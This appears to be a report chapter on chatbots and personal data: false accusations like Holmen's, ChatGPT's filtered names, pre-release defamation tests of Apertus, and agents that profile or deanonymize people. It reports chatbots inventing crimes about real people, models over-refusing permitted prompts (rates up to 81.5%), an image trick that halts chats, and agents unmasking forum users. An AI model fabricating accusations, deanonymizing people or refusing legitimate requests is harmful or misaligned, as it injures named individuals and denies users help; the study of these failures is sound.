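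That log also qualifies noyb's claim that OpenAI does not comply with people's right to see their data. It records that OpenAI answered an access request in June 2024, although noyb thought the answer was incomplete.

Holmen would face other obstacles under American defamation law. A lawyer interviewed in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025) pointed out that ChatGPT had shown the story only to Holmen. If Holmen forwarded it, the lawyer argued, he would become its publisher. He would also have to prove negligence and harm. noyb's GDPR claim avoids the first problem because it depends on whether the data were accurate, not whether anyone else read them.

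### Six names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how it deleted the text it had already displayed and showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response". Users soon found five more names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood's.

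The errors apparently came from a filter outside the language model. The names caused no errors when developers used OpenAI's models through its API, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that even asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left triggered the error.

Observers tried to work out what the six people had in common. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reviewed the guesses about each name. Some of the people told reporters what they had or had not done.

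| Name | What is on record | What observers guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, mayor | He threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements | His was the first name in the filter |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | He complained publicly in 2023 about an invented harassment scandal but filed no lawsuit | OpenAI wanted to prevent a repeat |
| Guido Scorza, data protection lawyer | He posted about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted | OpenAI met his request by blocking his name |
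| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | He had not asked OpenAI to exclude him and did not know the reason | His writing about AI had triggered the block |
| David Faber, television news anchor | No known complaint | He had made a GDPR request |
| David Mayer | OpenAI stated that a tool had flagged the name by mistake | One of several David Mayers had asked for removal |

OpenAI gave a specific explanation only for Mayer. It first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later added that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and it removed the block. A spokesperson declined to comment on individual cases, according to *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald.

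The evidence fits poorly with the most popular theory, which was that OpenAI had blocked the names of people who sued it. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* links the names to defamation lawsuits, but Turley had not sued, and Zittrain had not even complained. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI for defamation, yet Ars Technica found that his name caused no error. The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI cites work by both professors, but 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited there and had no trouble.

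The guesses about Mayer were no better. Users of a conspiracy forum settled on David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, who told the Guardian that he had not asked for his name to be removed. ChatGPT also answered questions about "David de Rothschild". Another candidate was a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. He had suffered frozen payments and disrupted travel because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the name David Mayer as an alias. Nobody has shown that the filter had anything to do with either candidate.

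Ars Technica claimed in its headline to know why the names stopped ChatGPT, but Techdirt objected that the article offered mostly speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the article, replied in the comments that the filter dated from OpenAI's settlement with Hood, and that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed them. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence, because a company that declines to discuss individual cases would probably say nothing whether he was right or wrong. The link to Hood is plausible, but the article itself says only that the filter "possibly" originated with the settlement.

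Three of the six people had publicly complained about ChatGPT or written about deleting their data from it, so a user who took an error message as a sign that the person had objected to something would have been right in at least half the cases. If the user had taken it as a sign of misconduct, they would have been wrong about Hood and had no evidence against Turley. The filter probably stopped ChatGPT from repeating false accusations against these two, but it also made their names more conspicuous. Turley complained that ChatGPT had first falsely accused him and then "effectively erased" him.

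The filter also affected people who shared a blocked name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. If OpenAI had added "Nora Miller" to the list after one woman complained, ChatGPT would also have stopped working for questions about several hundred other people with that name. Riley Goodside, an engineer, showed that someone could also abuse the block to stop a chat by hiding the name in faint letters in an image.

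After OpenAI removed the block, ChatGPT replied that "David Mayer" could refer to several people and asked for more detail, according to Entrepreneur. This is a better way to handle a common name because it reveals nothing about who complained and makes ChatGPT less likely to describe the wrong person.

In 2024, OpenAI's policy allowed anyone to ask the company to remove or limit access to data about them. In 2025, OpenAI was directing people to its Privacy Center for corrections and deletions under the GDPR. These procedures do not show what happens to the model after OpenAI accepts a request. In the birth-date case, OpenAI argued that blocking was the only option, so an accepted request may well have led to another filter.

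### A notice that appears for most names

Search engines face a similar problem when they delist pages about people in Europe. When Google began doing this in 2014, it added a notice that some results may have been removed under European data protection law. It showed the notice on searches for most names, including names for which it had removed nothing. Later that year, European data protection authorities advised that such notices were acceptable only if users could not conclude from them that a particular person had asked for a delisting.

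Google's notice is almost like the earlier example of a notice shown for everyone, so the firm's owner could infer almost nothing about Miller from seeing it above her results. It is still a useful general warning that the results may be incomplete. ChatGPT's error message had the opposite effect because it appeared for only a handful of names, which gave people a reason to ask what those names had in common.

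### Why complaints do not give an error rate

One confirmed case shows that a deployed chatbot can falsely accuse a private individual of murder, but we can't tell from it how often this happens, because nobody outside the company knows how many people asked about themselves and received a harmless answer.

Invented numbers show how little a count of public cases reveals. Suppose that 10 million people ask a chatbot about themselves:

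| Replies that invent a crime | People affected | Share who go public | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 2 |

The error rate in the second row is ten times as high, but the public record looks the same. Complaints are also missing not at random (MNAR). If a chatbot describes a plumber as a dentist, the plumber has little reason to contact a regulator, and if it correctly abstains about someone, that person has none. The people most at risk may never find out what a chatbot said about them. Holmen saw the false story about him because he asked the question himself, and Hood learned of his from members of the public. But if the owner asked about Miller and rejected her because of an invented conviction, she might never know why.

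### Testing a model before release

A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the names and examining every answer, including the harmless ones. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS lead the development of Apertus, a family of open models. Version 1.5 comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

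The testers imitated a user who looks up a real person and receives information that is partly wrong and damaging. They tested for two failures:

- **Accepting a false premise.** A two-stage prompt concerned a lawsuit that did not exist, and the testers checked whether the model would go along with it.
- **Mixing truth and invention.** The testers looked for answers with enough correct information to identify a private person but a false account of that person's life. This is what happened to Holmen.

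They used English, German, French, Italian and Serbian in Cyrillic script. They included Serbian as a low-resource language, one with relatively little text available for training.

The results varied considerably with the language and the person's name. The models refused in the "vast majority" of attempts to get a biography, but Xu and colleagues do not report a percentage or the number of names or prompts they tried. When the models did write something, they added disclaimers or wrote text that a reader could not reasonably connect with a real person. They almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. A private person's protection may therefore depend on the language of the prompt, as the apparent success of unlearning did in Lizzo and Heck's experiments.

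Xu and colleagues consider the models better in this respect than other commonly used open models, and saw no reason to block the release. That judgement is hard to check without numbers. Even if a model refused in 20 out of 20 attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 14%, because a model that fails 14% of the time has roughly a 5% chance of passing 20 independent attempts.

The high number of refusals may also reflect general caution. On a set of prompts designed to measure unnecessary refusals, the smaller model refused 3.6% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 81.5% in its final version. The larger model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues warn that some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so the trend is more meaningful than the exact figures. But a model this cautious might decline to discuss Miller without recognising that it had no information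 about her. A fuller test would include both private individuals and people with reliable public records, to see whether the model answers when it should.

The gaps in these models' knowledge are also partly deliberate. The developers removed personally identifiable information from the training data and excluded pages whose owners had opted out of crawling, even when older collections included them. They also used a training method that discourages word-for-word memorisation. These exclusions depend on the kind of information and the wishes of website owners, so a gap in a model's knowledge of Miller would be very weak evidence about her past.

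### When the traces are scattered

The Apertus test examined what a model writes about a person from its training. Many chatbots can now search the web, and some work as agents, carrying out a series of searches and deciding after each one what to look for next. A person who seems to have no public record may still have left traces that a simple search misses. An agent could find Miller in a running club's results, an old employer's newsletter and a photograph from a charity event.

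Chen and colleagues built such an agent to measure how much it could find about the 30 scientists in their study. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, it collected an average of 96 facts per person, compared with 15 for human experts, who took about 18 minutes. About 93% of the agent's facts were correct, while the experts made no errors. A typical profile by the agent therefore contained around seven errors. A fact counted as correct only if it was true of the right person, so some of the seven may have been true of somebody else.

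The agent also drew conclusions that no single page contained. In a survey, 60 people rated such inference a more serious invasion of privacy than collecting openly stated facts. They disagreed about whether looking up public information was an invasion at all. Deleting a page may not prevent such profiles. Chen and colleagues describe incidents in which chatbots kept showing information, including phone numbers, after people had removed the original posts.

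A person can leave traces online even where no page gives their name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent tried to work out who had written posts on the technology forum Hacker News. The 338 people in the test had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew the correct answers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers before giving the agent a summary of each person's posts.

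The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%), named the wrong person in 25 and abstained in 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In two smaller tests with Reddit users, it identified between 25% and 52% of the people, and between 72% and 90% of the names it gave were correct. The researchers also tried it on interviews with 33 scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They checked the results manually and judged that the agent had correctly identified nine and probably misidentified two, though they could not be certain.

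People who link a forum account to LinkedIn are unusually easy to identify, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. They expect the agent to identify a smaller share of ordinary users, but think that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same. If they are right, the agent's answers would be much less reliable for people with few public traces. Suppose that it could correctly identify only 5% of them:

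| Out of 1,000 people | Right name | Wrong name | Share of names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the Hacker News test | 669 | 74 | 10% |
| If the agent could identify only 5% | 50 | 74 | 60% |

Both rows have the same number of wrong names, but in the second row the wrong names outnumber the right ones. To protect private individuals, a developer would have to make the agent abstain more often about them than about people with extensive public records.

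The firm's owner would start from a name and look for facts, but could run into the same problem. Search makes a chatbot less likely to invent a conviction for Miller and more likely to find a real one belonging to another woman. The second error is harder to notice. The owner could become suspicious of an invented conviction after finding no source for it, but a namesake's conviction comes with a genuine newspaper report.
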